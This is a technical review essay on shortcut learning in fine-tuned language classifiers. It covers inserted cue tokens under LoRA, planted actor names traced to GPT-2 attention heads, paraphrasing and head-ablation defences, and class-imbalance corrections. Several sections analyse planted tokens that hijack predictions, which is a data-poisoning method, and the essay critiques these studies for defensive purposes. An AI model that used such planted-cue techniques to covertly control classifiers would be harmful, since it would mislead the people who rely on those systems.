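For most of their results, Sekhsaria and colleagues report how much higher balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on each class) is on a test set with inserted items than on the clean test set. The items appear in the same class and the same share of texts as in the training data, so they indicate the correct class and the difference is normally positive. Sekhsaria and colleagues call this difference "accuracy degradation", although it measures how much the items raise accuracy.

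These are gaps in percentage points on IMDB, with items in half of one class's reviews. "Heavy" means the items equal 10% of each chosen review's length.

| Model and inserted item | Amount | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 335M, country names | One | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Arctic, 335M, HTML tags | One | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Arctic, 335M, dates | One | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
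| Arctic, 335M, country names | Heavy | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Arctic, 335M, HTML tags | Heavy | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Arctic, 335M, dates | Heavy | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Arctic, 22M, dates, 500 steps | Heavy | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 |
| Arctic, 22M, dates, 30,000 steps | Heavy | 5.27 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.34 |

When one country name or tag is inserted, the gap grows with LoRA rank, but with heavy insertion it shrinks. Sekhsaria and colleagues conclude that higher rank makes a model rely more on a light cue and less on a heavy one. In the larger Arctic model, the gap shrinks with rank when a single date is inserted, which they treat as an outlier.

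Mateos Salles explains the reversal by separating the cue from the meaning of the text in the hidden representation. The cue's gradients point in almost the same direction in every text, so a rank-1 correction already captures the cue. Meaning needs several directions, so extra rank helps there. With light insertion, he argues, the cue alone brings the loss close to its minimum, so learning the meaning would lower it little further, and extra rank only strengthens the shortcut. With heavy insertion, the cue's gradient fades early in training, and a higher-rank correction can use its spare capacity for the text. He says this is not a formal proof.

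The first half of the argument doesn't fit the experiment. In both the light and heavy conditions, half of one class has the cue. The heavy condition puts more dates into the same number of reviews, so the presence of a date predicts the label equally well in both. A model that used only the cue would have an average loss of about 0.48, compared with 0.69 for a model with no information about the label. In both conditions, it could still lower its loss substantially by using the text.

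The mathematics also has a gap. The thesis uses a simplified model in which each class's weight update is a vector Uv, where U has r columns. LoRA trains both factors, so even at rank 1 the single column of U can become any vector, and the update is as flexible as at rank 64. Rank does limit the updates to the matrices inside a real transformer, but the thesis would have to make its argument for those matrices.

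The gap is also a poor measure of reliance. On IMDB, dates can only correct mistakes on the half of the positive test reviews that contain them. Those reviews make up a quarter of the balanced score, so the gap can't exceed a quarter of the share of positive reviews that the model misses when there is no date. The small Arctic model's gap of 20.14 points at rank 1 means that it missed at least about 81% of positive reviews when there was no date. Its gap of 6.97 points at rank 64 means that it missed at least about 28%.

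A shrinking gap can mean only that the model got better at clean reviews. A model that recognised 99% of clean positive reviews could have a gap of at most 0.25 points, even if adding a date to a negative review always changed its answer. Llama 3 8B had gaps below 1 point on IMDB at every rank, which might mean that dates don't affect it or only that it classifies reviews well. The main experiment can distinguish these explanations because it adds dates to both classes. Running it at every rank would show whether higher rank makes a model more robust.

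Training length accounts for much of the rank effect. After 500 steps, the small Arctic model's gap was 13 points larger at rank 1 than at rank 64. After 30,000 steps, the difference was less than one point. My best guess from these numbers is the simpler explanation that higher rank mostly speeds up learning. Extra rank would then help the model learn a cue that is hard to pick up, such as a single country name. When the cue is easy to pick up, like dates scattered through the whole review, extra rank would help mainly with the reviews themselves.

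The reversal is also less regular on the other datasets. With heavy insertion, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and larger in the other seven. The largest possible gap depends on the number of classes. It is about 10 points for the five-way common-sense questions, where several models had gaps of 9 to 10 points, and under 2 points for the 28 occupations.

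### Position, size and fine-tuning method

The position of the inserted items made almost no difference. In the 335-million-parameter Arctic model at rank 1, heavy insertion of dates gave gaps of 11.64 points when the dates were at the beginning of the review, 11.54 at the end and 11.66 in random places. The type of item mattered more when only one was inserted, as the first three rows of the table show.

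Larger models were not reliably less dependent on the inserted token. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.26 points on IMDB after 7,500 steps with heavy insertion of dates. Longer training reduced the gap in the small Arctic model but never eliminated it.

LoRA is probably not the cause of the problem. Sekhsaria and colleagues also fully fine-tuned models on IMDB and found gaps of 1.46 to 14.79 points. The 14.79-point gap was for Apple's 3-billion-parameter OpenELM, whose gap under LoRA with heavy insertion was between 1.19 and 8.64 points. Models fine-tuned with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, also depended on the cue.

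### Cleaning the training data

Sekhsaria and colleagues tested whether grammar-correction software would delete stray words. They inserted names such as "Houston" and figures such as "$5" into film reviews, then ran two correction tools, separately and combined. Between 69.5% and 95.1% of the inserted items survived. The tools fix grammar while keeping the vocabulary, so they tend to leave valid words such as names in place.

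Paraphrasing with a language model worked better on accidental artefacts. When Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B rewrote Rotten Tomatoes reviews, HTML markup survived in 6.7% and 3.1% of the reviews respectively, dates in 12.0% and 11.0%, and country names in 18.7% and 20.9%. The paraphrasing model tends to keep whatever it can work into the sentence. For example, it turned a stray "Aquamarine" into the title of the film under review but dropped a stray date.

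The researchers then fine-tuned DistilBERT on the paraphrased reviews and added the cue to clean test reviews. The share that got the wrong label fell from 50.1% without paraphrasing to 18.8% with it. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a companion paper, calls this a partial defence, but it may work better than that for these items. DistilBERT's ordinary error rate on these reviews was about 20%, so if the measure counts every wrong label, the cue may account for little of the remaining 18.8%. The 50.1% fits that reading, because a model that always follows the cue gets half of a balanced test set wrong. However, names that survived paraphrasing in more than three-quarters of the reviews still controlled the model.

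Paraphrasing can also reduce accuracy. DialoGPT, an older conversational model, scored 78.7% when trained on the original reviews but 59.4% when trained on paraphrases and tested on originals. Deleting HTML tags and date stamps with a simple search pattern takes less computation than paraphrasing and is more thorough, as long as someone knows to look for them.

### Attention entropy as a warning sign

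Sekhsaria and colleagues also propose checking the trained model by computing the Shannon entropy of an attention head's weights over the tokens of each text. Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated on a few tokens. If one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's, they recommend inspecting the dataset for spurious cues.

The published examples compare a positive review containing dates with a negative review without them, using one head of the smallest Arctic model. At rank 1, the head's entropy was 6.63 bits on the review with one date and 7.58 bits on the review without dates, a ratio of 87%. With heavy insertion, the ratio was 91%. At rank 64, the ratios were 92% with one date and 94% with heavy insertion. All four ratios are below the threshold.

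But entropy also depends on length. Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log₂ n bits. The positive review has about 190 words and punctuation marks and the negative one about 300, so even attention would give 7.57 and 8.23 bits, a ratio of 92%. These two reviews would fail the test even in a model that ignored dates. At rank 64 with one date, the measured ratio is about what length alone would produce. Only the rank-1 result with one date is clearly lower.

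Sekhsaria and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for datasets without a cue, and a cue could affect the prediction through an attention head other than the one they examined. Dividing each entropy by log₂ n would remove most of the length effect. Comparing the same review with and without the date would be better still. The change in the model's predicted probability between the two versions measures reliance on the date directly, without using attention.

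## Actor names in film reviews and the attention heads that use them

Comparing a classifier's answers with and without a cue can show that the classifier relies on the cue, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted shortcut to particular attention heads and then switched those heads off.

### Two planted names

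The ActorCorr dataset uses IMDB film reviews. Software finds actors' names in the reviews and replaces some of them with one of two chosen names, so the sentences still read naturally. The "Good" name goes into positive reviews and the "Bad" name into negative ones. In one pairing, Good is Morgan Freeman and Bad is Adam Sandler.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model with twelve blocks of twelve attention heads each, on 24,862 reviews. By default, 72 of these had a planted name. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* once gives this share as 0.03%, but 72 of 24,862 is about 0.3%.

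Such a rare cue hardly affects the average loss. If the loss on those 72 reviews would otherwise be 0.25, learning the names perfectly would lower the average over the whole training set by about 0.0007. But the planted names never contradict the label, so training on the planted reviews doesn't discourage the network from using them. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because if names appeared in test reviews at the same rate, the shortcut could change accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

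To measure reliance, the researchers test three versions of each review: the original, one with the Good name and one with the Bad name. Their measure, the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), uses only the names that contradict the review:

ACAC = ½ [(A_neg,original − A_neg,Good) + (A_pos,original − A_pos,Bad)]

Here A is the accuracy on negative or positive reviews with the name shown. For GPT-2 the two drops are 29.79 and 36.48 points, and their average is 33.1. Unlike the accuracy gap in the LoRA experiments, ACAC can be large even for a classifier that labels every clean review correctly.

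### Rarer names and less reliable ones

When 1% of the training reviews (about 249) contained names, GPT-2 misclassified nearly every review whose name contradicted its sentiment. Eshuijs and colleagues report that it misclassified all of them, but across four pairs of names it still got 1 to 7% of the negative reviews with the Good name right. When only 24 training reviews (0.1%) contained names, two of the four pairs caused a large drop in accuracy on these negative reviews. The pairs may differ because GPT-2 had learned something about the actors in pretraining, but with so few examples the choice of reviews could also matter.

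If an actor's name always agrees with the label, increasing its weight always lowers the loss, so no finite weight is best. If the name agrees 92.5% of the time, the best weight on the log-odds scale is ln(0.925/0.075) ≈ 2.5, which strong evidence elsewhere in the review can outweigh.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested an imperfect cue by inserting the names Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler into 5% of the reviews. The names always agreed with the label in one half of the training data and 85% of the time in the other. They then trained only a linear head on a frozen DistilBERT. With ordinary training, accuracy was 75.9% on clean reviews, 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when the two conflicted.

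So an impure cue still does plenty of harm. The ACAC of 18.6 points is lower than GPT-2's, although the names were about 17 times as common. That fits the earlier finding that a string inserted once is a weaker cue for a probe than for a fine-tuned model. The harm didn't increase steadily with the frequency of the names. ACAC was 16.0 points with names in 10% of the reviews and 29.1 with names in 25%.

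A weakness of ACAC is that opposite effects in the two classes can cancel. When Grunenwald and colleagues added a penalty for cues whose strength differs between the two halves of the data, ACAC fell to 4.9 points, but this figure combined a 14.8-point loss on negative reviews with a 5.1-point gain on positive ones.

### Splitting the prediction among the heads

In GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can include information from the whole review. The classifier uses that vector to make its prediction.

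Let d be the weight vector for "positive" minus the weight vector for "negative". The logit difference is the dot product of d with the final vector after layer normalisation has rescaled it. The classifier answers "positive" if this difference is above zero. Because the final vector is the sum of what every component has added, the dot product splits into one share for each component. Calculating these shares is called logit attribution.

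Suppose a classifier gives a negative review that mentions Morgan Freeman a logit difference (positive minus negative) of +1.0, so it wrongly labels the review positive. If one attention head contributes +2.5 and everything else contributes −1.5, the classifier would have been right without that head.

Logit attribution finds only the components that affect the answer directly. It can assign almost no share to an early layer that matters a great deal because it changes a later head's input. Path patching can find such a layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

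The method compares two inputs, here two versions of a review with different actor names. It tests the path from a sender, such as one attention head, to a receiver, which is a later component or the final vector.

1. Run the network on both versions and save what every head outputs.
2. Run it on the original again, with every head fixed at its saved output for the original, except the sender, which gets its output from the changed version. The feed-forward layers and layer normalisation calculate their results afresh.
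3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the network on the original once more, giving the receiver that saved input and letting everything after it run normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the one from the first run.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head, so the change in step 5 is due to the path under test. Researchers usually begin with the final vector as the receiver. Once they know which heads affect it, they use the queries, keys and values of those heads as the next receivers and work back towards the input.

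### The path from name to label

Eshuijs and colleagues found that the first feed-forward layer enriches the vectors at the actor's name with information that later heads use. Heads in the last few blocks then attend to the name and write a signal for one of the labels. The most important is head 11.2, which is head 2 of block 11, the last block (both are counted from zero).

The researchers call the result a premature decision, because these heads push towards a label before the classifier has taken the whole review into account. The vector at a name contains nothing from the words after it. If "Morgan Freeman" appears in the first sentence and the complaints come later, the signal that a head carries from the name to the last token doesn't reflect the complaints. "Premature" can't mean early in the network, since head 11.2 is in the last block.

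Some of this mechanism probably existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had already listed head 11.2 among those in GPT-2 small that handle people's names when the main name-copying heads are missing. They also found that the first feed-forward layer was the only one whose removal alone badly damaged performance on the Mary-and-John task. We may therefore learn little about shortcuts from its role in this one, and removing it would probably harm much else.

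A circuit is a set of components that together account for a behaviour. The researchers tested how much of the name's effect on the logit difference their circuit could restore by itself, and found that it restored 57% and 69%. The remaining 43% and 31% comes through other paths in the network.

Figures like these depend on how researchers average across reviews. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a name shifts the logit difference by 4 in each of two reviews, and a proposed circuit gives a shift of 8 in one and 0 in the other. The circuit's average shift is also 4, so it appears to explain 100% of the effect, but it explains none of it when the errors are measured review by review.

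Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the important heads differ from one trained model to another, and that rarer cues are spread over more components. Someone who trained the same model again would therefore have to repeat the search rather than assume that GPT-2's head 11.2 is the one that uses the shortcut.

### Tracing a head's signal back to tokens

Head-based token attribution (HTA) extends logit attribution from heads to tokens. Each token in the review adds one term to a head's output, its value vector times its attention weight. The head's output matrix maps that term into the running vector, and the dot product with d gives the token's contribution towards "positive" or "negative". The token's score is the sum of these contributions over the selected heads.

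For example, if a head gives "Freeman" an attention weight of 0.5 and its mapped value has a dot product of 5 with d, "Freeman" contributes +2.5. If the head gives "dull" a weight of 0.1 and the dot product is −2, "dull" contributes −0.2. The attention weights show that the head attends strongly to "Freeman", but not that this moves the prediction towards "positive". A head can also attend strongly to a token whose value has no effect on the label. HTA is therefore a better warning sign than the entropy of a head's attention.

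HTA covers only what the selected heads write directly, so it can miss a cue that reaches the answer through a feed-forward layer. The token it identifies also isn't always the source of the cue, because by the last block the vector at "Freeman" contains information from earlier words too.

### Switching off the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that responded to the planted names, without further training, and ACAC fell from 30 points to 6. Negative reviews with the Good name still lost about 11 points of accuracy, so positive reviews with the Bad name must have lost only about 1 for the average to be 6.

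The remaining 11 points could come from the part of the Good name's signal that travels outside those heads. Switching off the heads could also have made the classifier more likely to answer "positive" in general, which would protect positive reviews but leave negative ones exposed to misclassification. Comparing accuracy on clean reviews of each class before and after the heads are switched off would help distinguish these explanations.

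A study of toxicity classifiers shows why each class needs separate figures. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, which contains human-written comments, and on ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements about minority groups. They attacked the classifiers by substituting words until the answers changed, which cut accuracy on the altered texts to nearly zero. They then zeroed the output of each attention head in turn. In RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw, zeroing a single head raised accuracy on the altered comments by 70.4 points.

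The cost seemed tiny. With the two most vulnerable heads off, accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments fell by 0.17 points for BERT and 0.56 for RoBERTa. But only 7.9% of those comments are toxic. The researchers repeated the test with different shares of toxic text, and these are the points of accuracy lost on unaltered text:

| Classifier | 10% toxic | 50% toxic | 90% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.88 | 9.62 | 18.63 |
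| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.67 | 19.53 | 36.88 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | −0.63 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 2.35 | 0.45 | −1.03 |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that on Jigsaw these heads detect toxic comments. The size of the effect can be estimated from the reported numbers. RoBERTa's accuracy losses on Jigsaw lie almost on a straight line, which implies that removing the heads lowered accuracy on toxic comments by about 41 points and raised it on harmless ones by about 3. Its scores on balanced and unbalanced data imply that it originally caught about 63% of toxic comments. Without the two heads, it would catch about 21%.

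Most of the apparent robustness to attacked comments came from the classifier becoming less likely to label comments toxic. With the heads off, RoBERTa recovered 87.1 points when 10% of the attacked comments were toxic, but only 9.9 points when 90% were. These figures also fit a straight line, which implies that turning off the heads corrected nearly all the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic ones that it had disguised. BERT's figures on Jigsaw show the same pattern.

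On ToxiGen, performance fell slightly for BERT and rose for RoBERTa, so the result depends on the data as well as the network. Even so, a head that carries a shortcut may also carry evidence the classifier needs, and a test set dominated by one class can hide the drop in performance.

### What switching off heads cannot fix

Removing a few heads can't remove a cue that many components carry. An image classifier provides a possible example. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that attended to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays in 123 of 200 images. Switching it off in a diagnostic classifier changed 4.9% of the predictions on those 123 images and 5.2% on the other 77. Switching off all three heads they had identified as carrying the cue changed 9.8% and 11.7%, so neither step had an effect specific to the images where the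 head attended to the text.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the cue was spread over more components than they had found, but the classifier may simply have made little use of the stamped text. When they painted over the text, they measured the change in the head's attention, not in the diagnosis. The actor experiment is stronger on this point because reliance on the names was established before the search for the heads.

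Later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing head. Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual heads in several families of models. The compensation was usually partial, varied a lot between texts, and sometimes more than made up for the missing head.

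Perhaps 30% of this self-repair comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation scales up what remains. This scaling is fairly harmless for a classifier with two labels. In the earlier example, the shortcut head contributed +2.5 to a logit difference of +1.0. Removing the head leaves −1.5. Scaling that up by a tenth gives −1.65, so the scaling makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change its answer.

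Compensation by other heads is a bigger problem, because they could pass on the same cue. Head 11.2 has no attention heads after it, so only the feed-forward layer in its own block and the final normalisation can respond to its removal. If a shortcut head were in the middle of the network, many more components could take over from it.

How researchers switch off a head also matters. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name appeared, and keeps whatever the head always contributes.

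Finding the right heads also takes some knowledge of the cue. Path patching needs pairs of reviews that differ only in the actor's name, so someone must already suspect that actors' names influence the classifier. HTA needs less preparation because it can rank the tokens in any review, but someone must then recognise the spurious ones.

Switching off heads also leaves the training data unchanged. If someone fine-tuned the corrected classifier further on the same reviews, the actors' names would still predict the label, and the remaining heads could learn to use them. A redesigned attention mechanism, by contrast, could filter tokens throughout training.

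## Skewed classes and the accidental cues they create

Class imbalance causes two problems that are easy to confuse. A classifier needs more evidence to predict the rare label, which simple arithmetic on its scores can correct. It also has few examples of that label to learn from, so irrelevant words match the label by chance, and adjusting the scores doesn't remove these accidental cues.

### How a skewed split shifts the decision

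The log-odds of a label is the sum of the evidence in the text and the prior, which is the log-odds before considering the text. If 80% of film reviews are negative and 20% are positive, the prior for "positive" is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. A review with evidence worth +1.0 for "positive" then scores −0.39, a probability of 40%, so the classifier labels it negative. With equal classes, the same review would have a 73% chance of being positive. Bulgakov tests the pseudo-projector on both 80/20 and 70/30 splits. At 70/30, the prior is −0.85, so the review scores +0.15 and is narrowly labeled positive.

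If the classifier is used on reviews with the same split and all mistakes are equally serious, "negative" is the right answer, because six in ten such reviews are negative. A classifier that always answers "negative" has 80% accuracy but zero recall on positive reviews.

Suppose the evidence averages +1.125 in positive reviews and −1.125 in negative ones, with a bell-shaped spread around each average and a standard deviation of 1.5. Three rules then give these results:

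| Rule for answering "positive" | Accuracy | Recall on positives | Precision on positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.0% | 0% | None flagged |
| Evidence above 1.39 (ordinary training) | 84.9% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Evidence above 0 (prior removed) | 77.3% | 77.3% | 46.0% |

Removing the prior lets the classifier find far more of the positive reviews, but its accuracy drops below that of a classifier that ignores the text. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it matters to miss a positive review.

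### Threshold moving, logit adjustment and reweighting

Threshold moving leaves the trained network unchanged and changes the probability at which a text gets the rare label. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cancels an 80/20 prior, because the new threshold has a log-odds of −1.39, the same as the rare class under that prior. A review with a 40% probability of being positive then gets the positive label.

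Logit adjustment does the same for any number of labels. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract τ ln π from each label's logit, where π is the label's share of the training data and τ is a constant. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 become 2.36, 3.11 and 2.80 when τ is 1, so the prediction changes from the first label to the second. The rule aims to maximize balanced accuracy. It needs accurate probabilities, which networks often don't give, so Menon and colleagues recommend tuning τ. They also propose adding τ ln π to the logits during training and leaving it out at prediction time, which can lead a network to a different solution.

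Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number, usually the inverse of its class's share of the data. With an 80/20 split, each minority example counts four times as much as a majority example. At the optimum, this adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the minority class's log-odds, which again cancels the prior.

Large networks often don't stop at that optimum. If a network can fit every training example with almost no loss, multiplying those losses by four changes very little, and the same solution stays optimal. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) found in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that the weights mainly change the order of learning. They trained a small image network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150 and told the rare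 ones apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions end at the same solution.

Transformer text classifiers often combine class weighting with threshold tuning. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) reports weights of up to 48 for the rarest labels, followed by a search for each label's best threshold. The search raised macro-F1, the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, by 0.87 to 5.98 points over a threshold of 0.5. Reweighting can itself make 0.5 a poor threshold for F1. If a weight of 42 has its full effect, a threshold of 0.5 flags any text whose true probability of having the label exceeds 1/43, or 2.3%. That suits balanced accuracy but produces too many false alarms for a good F1.

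*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) cites a comparison across several datasets in which threshold moving helped more consistently than class weighting or synthetic minority examples. It is also the easiest remedy to try, as long as the threshold is chosen on examples that were not used to train the network.

The gains on text can be modest. Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *AutoTail-BSFGM*, sorted the titles of Chinese scholarly papers into 13 categories, using corrections for rare labels and small adversarial changes to the embeddings. On held-out test data, balanced accuracy rose by 1.22 points, while ordinary accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. Because they combined several changes, the rise can't be attributed to the class-prior correction alone.

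### Chance cues in a small class

Moving the threshold has the same effect as adding a constant to every text's score. The difference in score between a review with "Tuesday" and one without it doesn't change, so the classifier relies on the word as much as before.

Logit adjustment also assumes that the training examples of each class resemble those the classifier will see in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this fails for classes with few examples. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens each occur in half of all texts, about 55 of them will appear in at least 8 of 10 minority examples by chance, since the probability for each token is 56/1,024. With 100 minority examples, the probability that a given token appears in at least 80 is about one in two billion, so almost certainly none will.

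Most words are much rarer than that, but a vocabulary contains many of them. Of 10,000 words that each occur in 1% of texts, about 43 will appear in at least 2 of 10 minority examples. Each of those words looks at least 20 times as common in the minority class as it really is.

These cues can push new minority texts towards the majority label. Suppose each of the 55 tokens appears in 8 of 10 minority training examples and half of the majority ones, and a classifier adds up their evidence as if they were independent. A token's presence adds ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 to the score for the minority label, and its absence adds ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The tokens contribute about +10.6 to the score of an average minority training example. A new minority text, like any other text, contains only about half of them, so they contribute about −12.3. The classifier fits its training data very well but assigns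 new minority texts to the majority. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would limit the damage, but a threshold shift of 1.39 would hardly matter.

More majority examples help a classifier learn that a token is also common outside the minority class, but not how often the token occurs within that class.

Repeating the minority examples doesn't help with that either. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly eight to one. They balanced the classes by sampling toxic comments more often or by giving them more weight in the loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training and ended no better than without balancing. They think the network overfitted to the smallest group of toxic comments, which it saw repeatedly. Stopping training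 early seemed to limit the fall. Their best result on CivilComments came from discarding some of the harmless comments and then sampling the rest of the data evenly by class.

Class balancing also leaves systematic shortcuts in place. In Idrissi and colleagues' counts, the odds that a comment is toxic are 2.3 times as high if it mentions an identity as if it doesn't. Weighting toxic comments eightfold multiplies the odds for both groups by eight, so their ratio is still 2.3. Balancing the groups would remove that association, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that repeating or upweighting the smaller groups also reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments during training. Upweighting did the same on MultiNLI, where the classes were already balanced.

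### Correcting chance cues with counterfactual explanations

Hackstein and Bender argue in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) that the main problem with a rare class is that it has too few examples to show what defines it. They calculate that an irrelevant feature present in half of all examples has a 2^(1−n) probability of being the same in all n minority examples. For n = 10 this is 1 in 512, so about two of the 1,000 tokens above would be present in all ten examples or absent from all ten.

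Their experiments use images, not text. One task is to detect tumours in tissue slides (the Camelyon17 dataset). The other two are to detect whether a celebrity in a photo is smiling and whether the celebrity is male. The training sets have 100 or 200 minority images and at least ten times as many majority images.

The method first trains an ordinary image classifier with balanced batches. A second program then takes 1,000 training images and changes each one just enough to flip the classifier's answer. These altered images are called counterfactual explanations because they show what the classifier responds to. (The counterfactual edits in UNMASK instead start from a chosen cue.) A teacher then labels the altered images. If the teacher's label hasn't changed, the classifier was responding to something irrelevant. Finally, the method fine-tunes the classifier on the original and altered images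 with the teacher's labels.

These are the F1 scores with 30 majority images for every minority image. Focal loss, a standard remedy, gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

| Minority images | Task | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Focal loss | Counterfactual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Smiling | 74.9 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| 100 | Male | 78.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
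| 100 | Tumour | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| 200 | Smiling | 82.6 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| 200 | Male | 84.4 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| 200 | Tumour | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

The correction outperforms balanced batches by 4.7 to 7.1 points with 100 minority images, but by at most 1.4 with 200. Chance cues should weaken as the class grows, which could explain the smaller gain, but the benefit of any extra labelled data should also shrink. The teacher was another classifier trained on better data, rather than a human expert, so the correction brought in 1,000 new labels for a class with 100 or 200 examples. Giving the other methods 1,000 ordinary images labelled by the same teacher would show how much of the gain comes from the counterfactuals.

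Hackstein and Bender also tested a cue directly. They chose slides so that one hospital source supplied 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority. Group accuracy was lowest with equal classes, rose with moderately more majority images and fell again at 30 to 1. However, a feature that is equally likely to be present or absent would almost never appear in 90 of 100 images by chance. The experiment therefore tests how imbalance interacts with a strong shortcut, and the case for accidental cues depends mainly on the probability argument.

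For text, a language model could write the altered examples, but nothing in these results shows how well the correction would work there.

### Skewed labels within a concept

Labels can also be skewed within one subject while the dataset as a whole is balanced. If 80% of the reviews that mention food are positive, training can lead a network that detects food to add 1.39 to the log-odds of "positive" when it does. A single decision threshold can't correct this, because the offset applies only to reviews that mention food.

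In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in four collections of reviews and one set of yes/no questions. They used ChatGPT to mark which texts mentioned concepts such as food, music or price. On one concept that people had already marked, ChatGPT agreed with them 90.4% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B.

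For two labels, Bias@C starts with the accuracy on positive texts that mention a concept minus the accuracy on positive texts that don't, then subtracts the same difference for negative texts. A value above zero means the concept pushes the classifier towards "positive". For music in IMDB reviews, DistilBERT's value was 12.07 points. Its overall accuracy on reviews with and without music differed by less than 3 points, because higher accuracy on positive reviews offset lower accuracy on negative ones.

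Bias@C compares different texts, so a value above zero could also mean that positive reviews about music are easier to classify. The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data. When they kept only the more common sentiment for each concept, the value for food in restaurant reviews rose from −0.71 to 14.94. The value for service in Yelp reviews, where the more common sentiment was negative, fell from 2.44 to −3.85. Most values moved in the expected direction, although the value for music in IMDB fell from 12.07 to 8.25.

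The Yelp figure also shows that small values are hard to interpret. Most reviews that mentioned service were negative, so a shortcut should have produced a negative value in the original data too. If a test set had 200 positive reviews that mentioned a concept, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

The researchers compared three corrections on eight concepts with values above 1. Before correction, the average size of the bias was 4.90 points. Masking the ten words most associated with each concept lowered it only to about 4.4, probably because a review can mention food without using any of them. Deleting texts until the labels balanced lowered it to 3.43. The best method lowered it to 2.74 by having ChatGPT add the concept to existing texts with the under-represented label, for example by inserting a sentence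 about a small café into a complaint about a zoo. Nearly half of that improvement came from one concept, music. Because the concepts were chosen for their high values, some of those values would have fallen on a second measurement anyway.

Zhou and colleagues found weaker effects when GPT-3.5 classified texts using eight examples in its prompt. Skewed examples usually increased the bias, but average accuracy on texts with the concept fell only from 76.80% to 76.42%.

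UNMASK, a later method by Ravuru and Srivastava, could test more directly whether a classifier relies on a concept such as food, but only if a language model, rather than a short program, detected the concept.

### When rare classes merge in the head

A network can fit its training examples by relying on cues that match the labels only by chance. When several classes are rare and the imbalance is extreme, the classification head may be unable to tell the rare classes apart, even on the training data.

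On balanced data, long training tends to produce a pattern called neural collapse. The hidden representations of each class gather at their average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class points towards that class's average. With ten classes, the angle between any two weight vectors is about 96 degrees.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, calculated what happens when some classes are much larger than others. They replaced the encoder with freely adjustable hidden vectors, one for each training example, and limited the average squared length of those vectors and of the head's weights. As the imbalance grows, the common classes dominate the average loss, so the solution uses the limited length to separate them. The weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together and, beyond a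 certain ratio, become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The head then gives all the rare classes equal scores on any input, so it can only guess among them.

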